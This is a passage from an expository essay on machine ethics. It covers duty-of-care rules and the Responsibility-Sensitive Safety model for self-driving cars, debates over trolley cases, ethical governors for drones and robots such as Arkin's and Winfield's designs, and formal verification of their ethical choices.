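These rules don't depend on who caused the danger. In the running case, following them would steer the car towards the cyclist. Options B and C each carry a 0.2 chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, compared with 0.9 for option A, and B is the better option under these rules because C also risks hitting the tree. Avoiding collisions is therefore not enough to keep a planner from steering at an uninvolved person, and it needs the principle about bystanders as well.

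### Slowing down before the emergency

Much of the duty of care applies before anyone is in danger. Gerdes breaks the duty down into simple engineering requirements, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable speed. In the running case, the car can stop in time from 60 km/h but not from 80 km/h. If the designers treat 60 km/h as the prudent speed for that road, the car never has to choose between the three options.

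That result depends on the pedestrian stepping out 25 m ahead. If the distance were 15 m, the same car doing 60 km/h would still hit the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to be doing 50 km/h or less, or 27 km/h or less if the pedestrian were 5 m ahead. Slowing down makes dilemmas rarer and impacts gentler, but a car slow enough to prevent all of them would be of little use on most streets.

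*What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) treats making cases of unavoidable harm rarer as better than solving them, and warns that holding cars back until someone finds a satisfactory solution could delay safety improvements for everybody. This is a good reason not to wait for philosophers to agree, but it leaves open what the software should do in the cases that remain.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

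*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, expresses the duty of care as a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The researchers wanted a proof because test driving could not give them enough evidence. To show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

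RSS formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the vehicle ahead, should not cut in recklessly, should wait for others to give the right of way, should take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. The last rule resolves the running case more clearly than Gerdes's principles do. It excludes option C as well as option B, because hitting the tree would be another accident.

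The simplest part of RSS is a formula for the gap that a car must keep behind the one in front:

*d* = *v*_r × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρ* × *a*)² ÷ (2 × *b*_min) − *v*_f² ÷ (2 × *b*_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
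- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- *b*_min is the least braking the rear car will apply after the delay.
- *b*_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes only gently. For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

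The proof that this is enough uses the fact that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, which makes the gap between them smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. Only those two moments need checking. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, so it moves from one safe moment to the next without a collision.

RSS treats sideways distance the same way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the limit they crossed last determines the response. A car that has come too close to the one ahead brakes, while a car that has drifted towards its neighbour stops drifting. If the neighbour fails to respond properly, the car must also take evasive action, as long as this does not violate its obligations to anyone else.

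### What RSS guarantees

If every road user follows the rules, and the assumptions about braking and acceleration hold, there are no collisions. A single car that follows the rules among people who don't is guaranteed only not to cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car with other vehicles on every side. It can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by staying parked.

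The guarantee also depends on which numbers people choose. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance would have been 45 m, and a car following at 40 m could hit it. Setting *b*_max to infinity would cover every possible braking rate, but the gap would grow to 65 m because the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what drivers may expect of each other. The choice is partly ethical, because a shorter gap lets more traffic through but puts the people in both cars at greater risk.

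Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points to further limits. The formula uses the speeds and positions that the car perceives, which may be wrong. Each kind of traffic situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of them. It is also hard to prove that a planner built on machine learning will always comply. To address this, Hasuo lets the complex planner drive while an RSS condition holds and has a simple, predictable controller take over when the condition is about to fail.

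Other researchers have strengthened the mathematics of RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions, and turns the verified model into code that preserves that guarantee. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, because the original equations gave no way to derive the rules' logical consequences.

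RSS can also be used to assign blame. Hasuo reasons that liability for a crash falls on whoever broke the rules, not on a car that followed them. This would set a clear boundary on manufacturers' liability, the lack of which he describes as a major obstacle to deployment. But a car can be blameless and still have had a better option, and the proof doesn't establish which of several bad options it should take.

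Standards bodies have adopted the general approach of RSS but not its formula. Hasuo singled out the work on IEEE 2846 as the most notable effort to bring RSS into a standard. That standard, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. It does not set values for those assumptions or require anyone to use RSS.

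### Whether trolley cases matter

People in the industry often go further than Gerdes and deny that there is a dilemma to solve. David Twohig, a former employee of the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth because, he argues, a self-driving car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident. The French motoring site Caradisiac reported his views in August 2026 in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die"). Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) argued more mildly that engineers are teaching cars to avoid harm altogether, as human drivers do, and that coverage of trolley experiments may be adding to public distrust.

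Manufacturers can keep a promise that their cars will not rank victims, because a car that always brakes in its lane does not need to rank anyone. But Twohig's reason for the promise is wrong. The car surrounded by traffic cannot prevent every accident, as Mobileye's own researchers accept, and neither can the car in the running case once the pedestrian has stepped out. Gerdes, who is more careful, thinks it fair for the industry to say that it isn't programming trolley problems, but also fair for others to ask what the car would do. RSS does not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but a car running it would still do something in one, whether or not anyone had designed that behaviour.

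Several philosophers also think that trolley cases get too much attention, but for other reasons. Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction from ordinary ones, such as how a car should behave at a pedestrian crossing. These ordinary situations set the interests of pedestrians against those of people in vehicles, and every car of a given model handles them the same way, thousands of times a day. He thinks the question is political because a city or a society has to agree on how to balance these interests, whereas in a trolley case each person gives a private moral verdict. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, likewise found that researchers had neglected routine decisions like overtaking a cyclist.

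Himmelreich also sees a tension within the cases, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. This combination is physically possible in the running case, since a car that can't stop within 25 m can still move about 3.4 m sideways. But it would be difficult for the car to recognise everyone involved and predict its own path at the limit of its tyres' grip in little more than a second.

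In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids described three ways in which programming a car for accidents differs from the trolley problem. Many people make the decision together and in advance, so they can consider far more than the few facts the trolley problem provides. They can't set aside moral and legal responsibility, as the thought experiment does. And they have to reason about risks, whereas the person at the switch knows exactly who will die. These differences lead Nyholm and Smids to doubt that the trolley literature is the right place to look for guidance, but they don't imply that accident programming is unimportant.

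Geoff Keeling replied to the critics in 2020, rejecting the arguments that trolley cases don't matter because they won't happen and that real crashes are too different from them morally. He argued that the cases are useful because they isolate a morally relevant feature so that people can judge whether it makes a difference, even if the exact case never occurs. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* adds that people drive an estimated 12 trillion miles worldwide each year, so something that happened once in 12 billion miles would still happen about 1,000 times a year.

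Keeling has the stronger argument here. Gerdes explains his principles with a choice between hitting a bicycle and swerving into an oncoming car, and describes them as a solution to the trolley problem for cars. Without a case like this, it would be hard to see that the rules he wrote with Thornton send a car towards an innocent cyclist. Himmelreich may still be right about where most of the effort should go. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that accident scenarios have dominated a field that also has to deal with mixed traffic, responsibility for crashes and the loss of driving jobs.

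### Hard cases for the duty of care

Gerdes's principles work best when one person has clearly broken the rules. Suppose instead that a tyre bursts and the car slides towards the kerb, able to steer only enough to hit either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Neither of them created the conflict, so the car cannot resolve it with the person who did. Gerdes mentions mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes as causes of collisions, but he explains what the car should do only when a road user breaches a duty. Hasuo leaves freak events out of the model. He writes that if a comet hits the vehicle in front, the car behind is not responsible for the crash. This addresses liability but does not determine where the car should steer.

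The car may also be at fault. If 60 km/h was the prudent speed in the running case, a car doing 80 km/h was already breaching its duty of care before the pedestrian appeared. If it then brakes in its lane, the pedestrian bears nearly all the risk created by the maker's mistake. The principle about bystanders still protects the cyclist, but it no longer distinguishes the pedestrian from the passenger, because neither chose the speed.

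Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, draws on the law on emergencies where every option does some damage. Courts in England and America have long had to decide when necessity can justify harming one person to save another. In the best-known English case, *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him and survive. The law also distinguishes justified acts from wrong but excusable ones. Lin's panicking driver may have an excuse, but the programmer would need a justification, and the sailors' case suggests that saving more lives may not be enough.

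The car may also owe the same duty to two people and be able to protect only one, as when pedestrians step out from both sides of the road at once and it has room to miss either but not both. Gerdes and Thornton foresaw situations in which no path satisfies every constraint. They propose replacing the constraint with a very high penalty, so that the planner violates it as little as possible, and they acknowledge that this brings back reasoning about consequences. If hitting any pedestrian carries the same penalty, the car will steer towards one pedestrian on the right rather than two on the left. Gerdes later rejected counting victims in this way. Designers could avoid it by having the car brake in a straight line whatever the numbers, but they would have to add that rule themselves, because the duty of care favours neither side.

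RSS can also impose conflicting duties. On a road with parallel lanes, a car can work out its duty to each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest one. Where routes cross or merge, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that its duties to two vehicles can contradict each other, with one requiring it to go straight and the other requiring it to follow a bend. They resolve such conflicts by giving one route priority, as traffic law does. Priority can't resolve a conflict between duties to two pedestrians who have both stepped into the road, because neither has right of way over the other.

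Breaking a traffic rule to save a life is less of a problem. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car whose lane was blocked. When the lane markings were a strict constraint, the car stopped and stayed there. When crossing them only incurred a penalty, the car could pass on the left if the road was clear or use the hard shoulder if that was safer. Gerdes now holds that a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a collision, without endangering anyone else, violates the traffic code but does not break the law.

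He has become stricter about breaking rules for convenience. In 2016, he and Thornton suggested that cars weigh traffic laws against other goals, as people do when they slightly exceed the limit or roll through a stop sign, because a car that never broke the law might hold up traffic and lose public acceptance. By 2023 he thought that only the need to avoid a collision could justify a violation, and that a car had no legal basis for speeding just because the drivers around it were. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* supports the stricter view, arguing that people would probably see a car that rolls through stop signs as an unreasonable risk, even if it did so only when the junction was clear, because its makers would have programmed it to break the law.

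The exception for avoiding collisions does not extend to rescues. Gerdes and Thornton made the car responsible for not starting a collision, but not for preventing harm, so that it would never have to sacrifice itself in an accident that did not otherwise involve it. An empty robotaxi could therefore drive past a fallen cyclist even if stopping across the lane might shield the cyclist from an approaching lorry. Foot considered helping people a duty too, though a weaker one than not harming them.

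## The case for an ethical governor that can overrule the machine's planner

An ethical governor overrules a more complex planner when the machine is about to break an ethical rule, just as Hasuo's simple controller does for the rules of RSS.

The reasons for making the governor a separate component are mostly engineering ones. A robot's software recognises objects, finds routes and controls the motors, and much of it may be machine-learned code that nobody can read. If designers scattered ethical rules through that software, an inspector would have to examine the whole system to check that they held. A governor can be small enough to read and test on its own, and its rules still apply after a company replaces the planner. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, add that a check just before the robot acts works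 as a fail-safe. They accept that designers could instead spread ethical functions through the controller, much as the human brain probably uses the same machinery for ethical and other decisions.

A separate governor is also easier to change. A hospital with a new policy on waking patients could edit one rule without changing the software for walking and grasping. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which applies written ethical rules to an assistive robot as it runs, lists easy modification as an advantage. But this also makes the rules easier to weaken, and the risk of tampering later led Winfield, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, to doubt whether cars should have such rules.

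This leaves open what the rules should be. In the running case, a governor that blocked every action likely to hurt someone would block all three options while the car kept moving at 80 km/h. A governor therefore needs either a harmless action to fall back on or a way to rank harmful ones.

### Arkin's governor for weapons

A weapon can usually fall back on holding its fire. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a governor for a simulated armed drone. Dennis and Fisher write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that it is usually credited as the first system to implement ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. In Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), he calls the governor a "bolt on component" at the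 end of an existing system, where it grants or denies permission to fire.

The governor stores each rule with a record of whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, which law or order it comes from, what it means in plain English, and the logical condition under which it applies. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the drone has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory.

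When the drone's controller proposes an attack, the governor first assembles the evidence. It turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone", and it does this afresh for every proposed attack. It then makes four checks:

1. **Identification.** The drone must be sufficiently certain what the target is, by a threshold that people set before the mission.
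2. **Prohibitions.** If the condition of any active prohibition is true, the governor blocks the attack.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must require the attack. If none does, the governor blocks it even though no rule forbids it.
4. **Proportionality.** The expected damage to other people and buildings must be acceptable, given the military importance of the target.

To check proportionality, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage, skipping any position that breaks a prohibition. It compares that damage with a limit that depends on the target's importance, which a person has rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 permits no collateral damage, 2 permits low damage, 3 or 4 medium, and 5 high. If the best position exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective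 weapon. If no weapon qualifies, the drone doesn't fire. After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule was responsible, so the planner or a commander can look for an alternative.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in two simulated missions. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The orders required attacks on convoys, and the governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It approved the attack, although the target's importance was rated only 2.

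The governor combines the two devices that Gerdes and Thornton distinguished. Its prohibitions are constraints that no military advantage can outweigh, while casualties are a cost to minimise. It counted the deaths of the people in the taxi as part of that cost. Anyone reading the rules can see exactly where this happened and object to it, which is an advantage over a planner that had learned from data to accept the same deaths.

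The case that the governor would protect people in practice is weaker, because its checks depend on the accuracy of the evidence it receives. Arkin's group assumed that a drone could tell combatants from civilians and estimate how certain each identification was, but Dennis and Fisher point out that the demonstrations supplied this information in advance. Arkin told Robohub that such systems should have only narrow tasks, such as clearing a building in a war between states, and that he never intended this governor for use in the field. Nobody had tested the governor on a real robot when Winfield, Michael and colleagues reviewed the subject in *Machine Ethics*. Arkin also told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense would use it.

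### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin later adapted the design for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles and look blank. Caregivers then misjudge what they feel and may come to treat them with less respect. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot that attends therapy sessions and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk. This governor has no planner to overrule. It monitors the patient and caregiver, and the robot stays out of the conversation until one of six rules applies.

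Four of the rules prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawing into silence. The other two require that the patient stay until the session ends and that everyone be safe. Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical manuals and gave each a trigger that a robot can measure. To detect yelling, for instance, the robot records the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, then checks whether the voice stays above that level by a set margin for a set time. Speech that overlaps the caregiver's counts as an interruption unless it is only something like "uh-huh". A pressure sensor in the seat shows whether the patient has left.

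The decision to fire is yes or no, but a robot in a therapy session needs a different response for each problem. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each linked to its own intervention. In a safety test that Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe, the robot warns the caregiver that the patient has reacted badly to a medicine before.

In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim reports running the system on a humanoid robot, showing videos of its interventions to people aged 60 or older, and interviewing them about whether its responses were appropriate. The interviews test how the interventions look to observers but don't show whether they improve care. Because the rules are written down, a gap in them is easy to find. Five of the six cover only the patient's conduct, although a caregiver can also shout or interrupt.

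### Winfield's consequence engine

Arkin's drone and the therapy robot compare the present situation with stored conditions. A consequence engine is a governor that instead simulates each possible action and compares the predicted harm. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one built for e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching. In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole in the ground that the person hasn't seen.

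The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats the same steps every half second:

1. It loads the current positions and headings of the robot, the person and the hole into a simulator.
2. It takes one action open to the robot and simulates the next ten seconds, including what the person will do.
3. It scores the result for the robot and for the person, from 0 (safe) through 4 (a low-speed collision) to 10 (falling into the hole).
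4. It repeats this for every other candidate action. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second is enough for 300 simulated seconds, or 30 actions.
5. It applies an if-then rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller.

The rule has two branches. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. With only four candidate actions, the scores might look like this:

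| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

The person's scores are not all equal, so the second branch applies and the robot moves ahead and to the right. It does this to stop the person falling, even though the move causes a collision and puts the robot at some risk. If the person were walking safely in another direction, every score in the third column would be 0, and the robot would turn left or stand still.

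The rule doesn't add the two harms together. Adding them would select the same action here, with a total of 8 against 10 for the next best. But if the collision would destroy the robot, raising the robot's harm score from 4 to 10, the rule would still select the collision even though its total would now be 14. A robot with this rule would stop for the fallen cyclist whom Gerdes and Thornton's car could drive past, if its simulator predicted that stopping would help.

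The engine handles only a narrow part of ethics. It simulates one future for each action, so its scores, unlike those in the running case, include no probabilities. Dennis and Fisher add that simulation suits physical safety but is a poor way to establish risks to free will. In their example, a home-support robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers, then leave them alone. If the robot applied Winfield's rule to everything harmful, it would take away the cigarette.

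### Saving one, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with a second e-puck standing in for the person. They added a virtual hole, 60 cm square, that the second robot could not detect. The simulator ran on a laptop linked to the ethical robot by WiFi, and an external tracking system supplied the positions. The candidate actions were moves to 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal.

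Alone in the arena, the ethical robot avoided the hole every time. When the second robot drove towards the hole, the ethical robot left its route to get in the way, then continued to its goal. It saved the second robot in every run. The rescue worked because the second robot automatically turned away from obstacles, which a distracted pedestrian might not do.

The researchers then added a third robot, so that two "humans" were heading for the hole from equal distances. In Winfield's own account (2014), a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, he gives the results of the 33 runs:

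| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The ethical robot saved at least one of the other two robots in about 58% of runs. In the 14 failures, it had time to reach one of them, but it started towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither.

The robot dithered because its engine runs continuously and can change the decision every half second, as Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. The engine keeps no memory of the rescue the robot has already begun. When the two dangers are almost equal, a tiny change in position can change which one the engine ranks as more serious and send the robot the other way. The successful runs also depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment. Sometimes the engine detected one danger first,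 and the ethical robot was already on its way before the other appeared.

Winfield and colleagues had left out a rule for choosing between the two endangered robots because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. Choosing whom to save is an ethical question, but the failures came from not sticking to a choice, and hardly any ethical theory would prefer saving nobody to saving one of two at random. Across the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. If it had tossed a coin at the start of each run and kept to the result, it would have saved at least 33, assuming it was as reliable as in the trial with one endangered robot.

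A car could dither too. In the running case, a planner that recalculates ten times a second makes about 14 decisions before the car reaches the pedestrian. If small changes in its estimates kept reversing the ranking of options B and C, the car would steer alternately left and right and continue roughly straight, without using the tyres' full grip to brake. Designers can prevent this by making the car commit to a manoeuvre, but the car must still be able to abandon it if, say, the cyclist swerves into its new path.

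The experiment also exposed a gap in the if-then rule. "The least dangerous outcome for the person" is clear when there is one person, but with several, the rule needs some way to combine their scores. Building a governor determines where the rule goes in the machine, but it doesn't resolve the arguments over utilitarian weights, Rawls and the duty of care.

### Humanoid robots and ranked rules

Winfield's group moved on to NAOs, which are small humanoid robots. Vanderelst and Winfield gave one Asimov's laws in order of priority: protect humans, obey them, protect yourself. They chose the laws as a convenient test and did not recommend them as a moral code. They also partly addressed the dithering by having the governor impose an action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2, but they didn't test this with two people in danger. If two rescues scored about the same, the margin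 would apparently leave the robot on its current course, which might not lead to either person.

A governor that only vetoes actions can't start a rescue that the planner never proposed. The e-puck system avoided this problem by having the controller propose every point on the grid, but that would take too long in most real settings. It also meant altering the controller, which defeats part of the purpose of a separate layer. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues gave the governor its own small planner in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). If every action proposed by the controller would leave the human too close to danger, this planner suggests three points at which the robot could block the human's path.

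They also stopped combining everything into a single score, because that made decisions hard to explain and verify. Their governor first compares two actions by the human's distance from danger. If both are safe enough, it compares how well they carry out any order from the human, and then the robot's distance from danger. A log, which they call an ethical black box, records the options, the scores and the rule that decided between them, so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision.

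The five experiments took place in a 3 by 2.5 m arena with two objects, A and B. Object A was dangerous. A second NAO robot played the human and stopped whenever the ethical robot came within half a metre.

| The "human" | Ethical robot's task | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stood still | Go to A | Went to B to protect itself |
| Stood still | Go to A, as an order | Went to A |
| Walked to A | Go to B | Blocked the human, then went to B |
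| Walked to A | Go to A, as an order | Blocked the human, then went to A |
| Walked to A | Go to B, with extra rules | Blocked the human closer to A, then went to B |

The extra rules in the last experiment made the robot prefer a meeting point where it would arrive well before the human. The spare time made up for errors in the predicted walking speeds, and the robot intercepted the human from directly in front instead of from the side. This change took only two added rules and a shorter danger distance, which supports the claim that a governor is easy to modify.

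The experiments show that the ranking works as intended in these situations, but they give little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. Bremner and colleagues report one representative run of each. The ethical robot walked at about 4 cm per second, over 500 times slower than the car in the running case, and nobody repeated the test with two endangered humans. Some ethical choices are also built into the numerical settings, since a larger safety distance for the robot would make it more likely to protect itself. The governor is also no longer very small, because it now includes a simulator, a model of human behaviour and a planner. The researchers formally verified only the module that ranks the actions, and a wrong prediction could still lead to the wrong action even if the ranking is correct.

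Researchers are still developing the idea. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) extends it to robots that handle objects. But Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none were likely to be for some years.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises both Arkin's and Winfield's designs for judging only single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour departs from what is acceptable. The criticism applies to the pedestrian example, where a governor that checked only emergency manoeuvres would have nothing to check until the pedestrian stepped out. To prevent the emergency, it would also have to check the car's speed beforehand.

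## What formal verification proves about a governor

Winfield's 33 runs with two endangered robots show only what happened in those runs. Model checking can establish that something never happens, because it examines every possible execution of a program or of a model of it. It works best on programs with a small, finite number of states, so it is better suited to a separate governor than to a whole robot.

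Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine for formal verification. The program on the e-pucks gave each action a weighted sum of scores and worked from positions that could take infinitely many values. In less than a week, the researchers replaced it with a short Java program, which they examined with the model checker AJPF. AJPF runs the program itself. Wherever events could go more than one way, it follows one branch, then returns to try the next, until none are left.

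### How the rebuilt engine filters actions

Like the original, the rebuilt engine simulates every available action and labels each one with its predicted outcomes. For example, it might label a move to a particular square "human falls into the hole, robot safe".

It then filters the list using two settings the designers chose beforehand. The order of precedence ranks the groups who may be harmed, with humans first and robots second. The severity map assigns each outcome a score, such as the e-puck values of 0 (safe), 4 (collision) and 10 (fall).

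The engine starts with the first group in the order. For each action *a*, it adds up the severity of everything the action would do to that group, *g*, to get a total *S*(*a*, *g*). It keeps the action with the lowest total, or all the tied actions if there are several, so *a* stays only if *S*(*a*, *g*) ≤ *S*(*a*′, *g*) for every other action *a*′ still on the list. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the next group. If several actions remain after both passes, the robot's ordinary controller takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

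Suppose the robot has four possible moves:

| Move | Severity for human | Severity for robot | First pass (human) | Second pass (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | Kept | Removed |
| Q | 0 | 4 | Kept | Kept |
| R | 4 | 4 | Removed | |
| S | 10 | 0 | Removed | |

The robot takes move Q. If Q were unavailable, only P would remain after the first pass, and the robot would drop into the hole to spare the human a low-speed bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for cases like this, where a very bad outcome for the robot might outweigh a minor one for a human.

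### Proofs on a grid

To check the robot together with its surroundings, the researchers replaced the arena with a grid of 5 × 5 squares. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can reach any square in one step, but it travels in a straight line and falls in if the line crosses the hole.

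AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes one does. This happens when a human is standing at the edge of the hole, the hole lies between the human and the robot, and the robot would fall in before reaching the human.

The researchers could prove only that a human does not fall if the robot can always find a safe path to that human when it believes they are in danger (Dennis, 2023, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*). A "belief" here is a statement that the program has stored as true. The proof succeeded for both humans, even though the robot can save only one of them if both step towards the hole at once. Whenever this happened, the hole blocked the robot's path to the second human, so the condition was false and the proof did not guarantee that human's safety.

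The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never falls, and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875, even though the engine treats both humans equally. The difference comes from a route-planning preference in the ordinary controller, which nobody had written as an ethical rule. Before either human is in danger, the controller sends the robot to the safe square closest to its goal. This is always the same far corner, and from there the hole blocks the way to the second human.

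The engine could not prevent this because it simulates only one action at a time. It cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave it with only harmful ones later.

These probabilities do not predict how often the e-pucks would succeed. The robot on the grid reaches any square in one step, so it cannot switch back and forth between two rescues as the ethical e-puck did. The humans on the grid also move at random, whereas the endangered e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole.

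### Checking the engine without a world

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine with no grid at all. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the human is in a collision, the robot falls, the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for the four together. AJPF explored them all and proved two things about the engine's choices:

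- If the human falls under the selected action, the human also falls under every other action.
- If the robot falls under the selected action, then under every other action the human falls, the human is in a collision or the robot falls.

These results are more general than those from the grid because they don't depend on how the predictions were made. But they assume that each outcome occurs at most once per action, whereas the engine is meant to add up the harm to everyone in a group. With three people present, three low-speed collisions would score 12 and one fall would score 10, so the engine would let one person fall to save three from being bumped. The first property would then be false, which a designer who read only the proof could easily miss.

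Bremner and colleagues later used the same method on the module that ranks actions by Asimov's laws. AJPF tried every combination of preferences between two or three tasks. The module selected a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or the second. However, AJPF checked a Java model generated from the robot's Python code, not the Python itself. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend developing a checker that works directly on Python.

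### Ranked principles for unmanned aircraft

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster considered an unmanned aircraft that normally follows plans complying with the Rules of the Air, which the researchers assume to be ethical. When none of these plans applies, or those the aircraft has tried have failed, a separate planner proposes new ones and labels each with the ethical principles it might break.

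Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions of an ethical principle and an ethical policy in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. If a statement such as "no person is harmed" is an ethical principle, the aircraft treats it as unethical to make the statement false or let it become false. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to break them, with ties allowed.

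A plan that breaks no principle is best. If every plan breaks at least one, the aircraft compares the plans in pairs. It ignores the principles that both plans break and compares each plan's most serious remaining violation. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If the two are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

The 2016 example is an emergency landing. The principles, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft and not to damage property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites. Among other things, they showed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

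For their 2013 conference paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked out three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In two of them, the aircraft makes a single choice. A higher rank in the table means a more serious violation.

| Emergency | Plan | What the plan puts at risk, with rank | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | Yes |
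| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a member of staff (3) | |
| | Continue | A manned aircraft (4) | |
| Fuel runs low | Field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4) | |
| | Field with people | Low-flying rule (2), people (5) | |
| | Empty public road | Low-flying rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Yes |

In the third scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The unmanned aircraft then breaks that rule and turns left. If this also fails, it returns to base rather than make an emergency landing.

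AJPF examined every order in which these manoeuvres could succeed or fail. It checked four properties, exploring 54 states in less than half a minute for each. Together, the four results prove that if the chosen plan breaks a principle, every plan not yet tried breaks one that is at least as serious.

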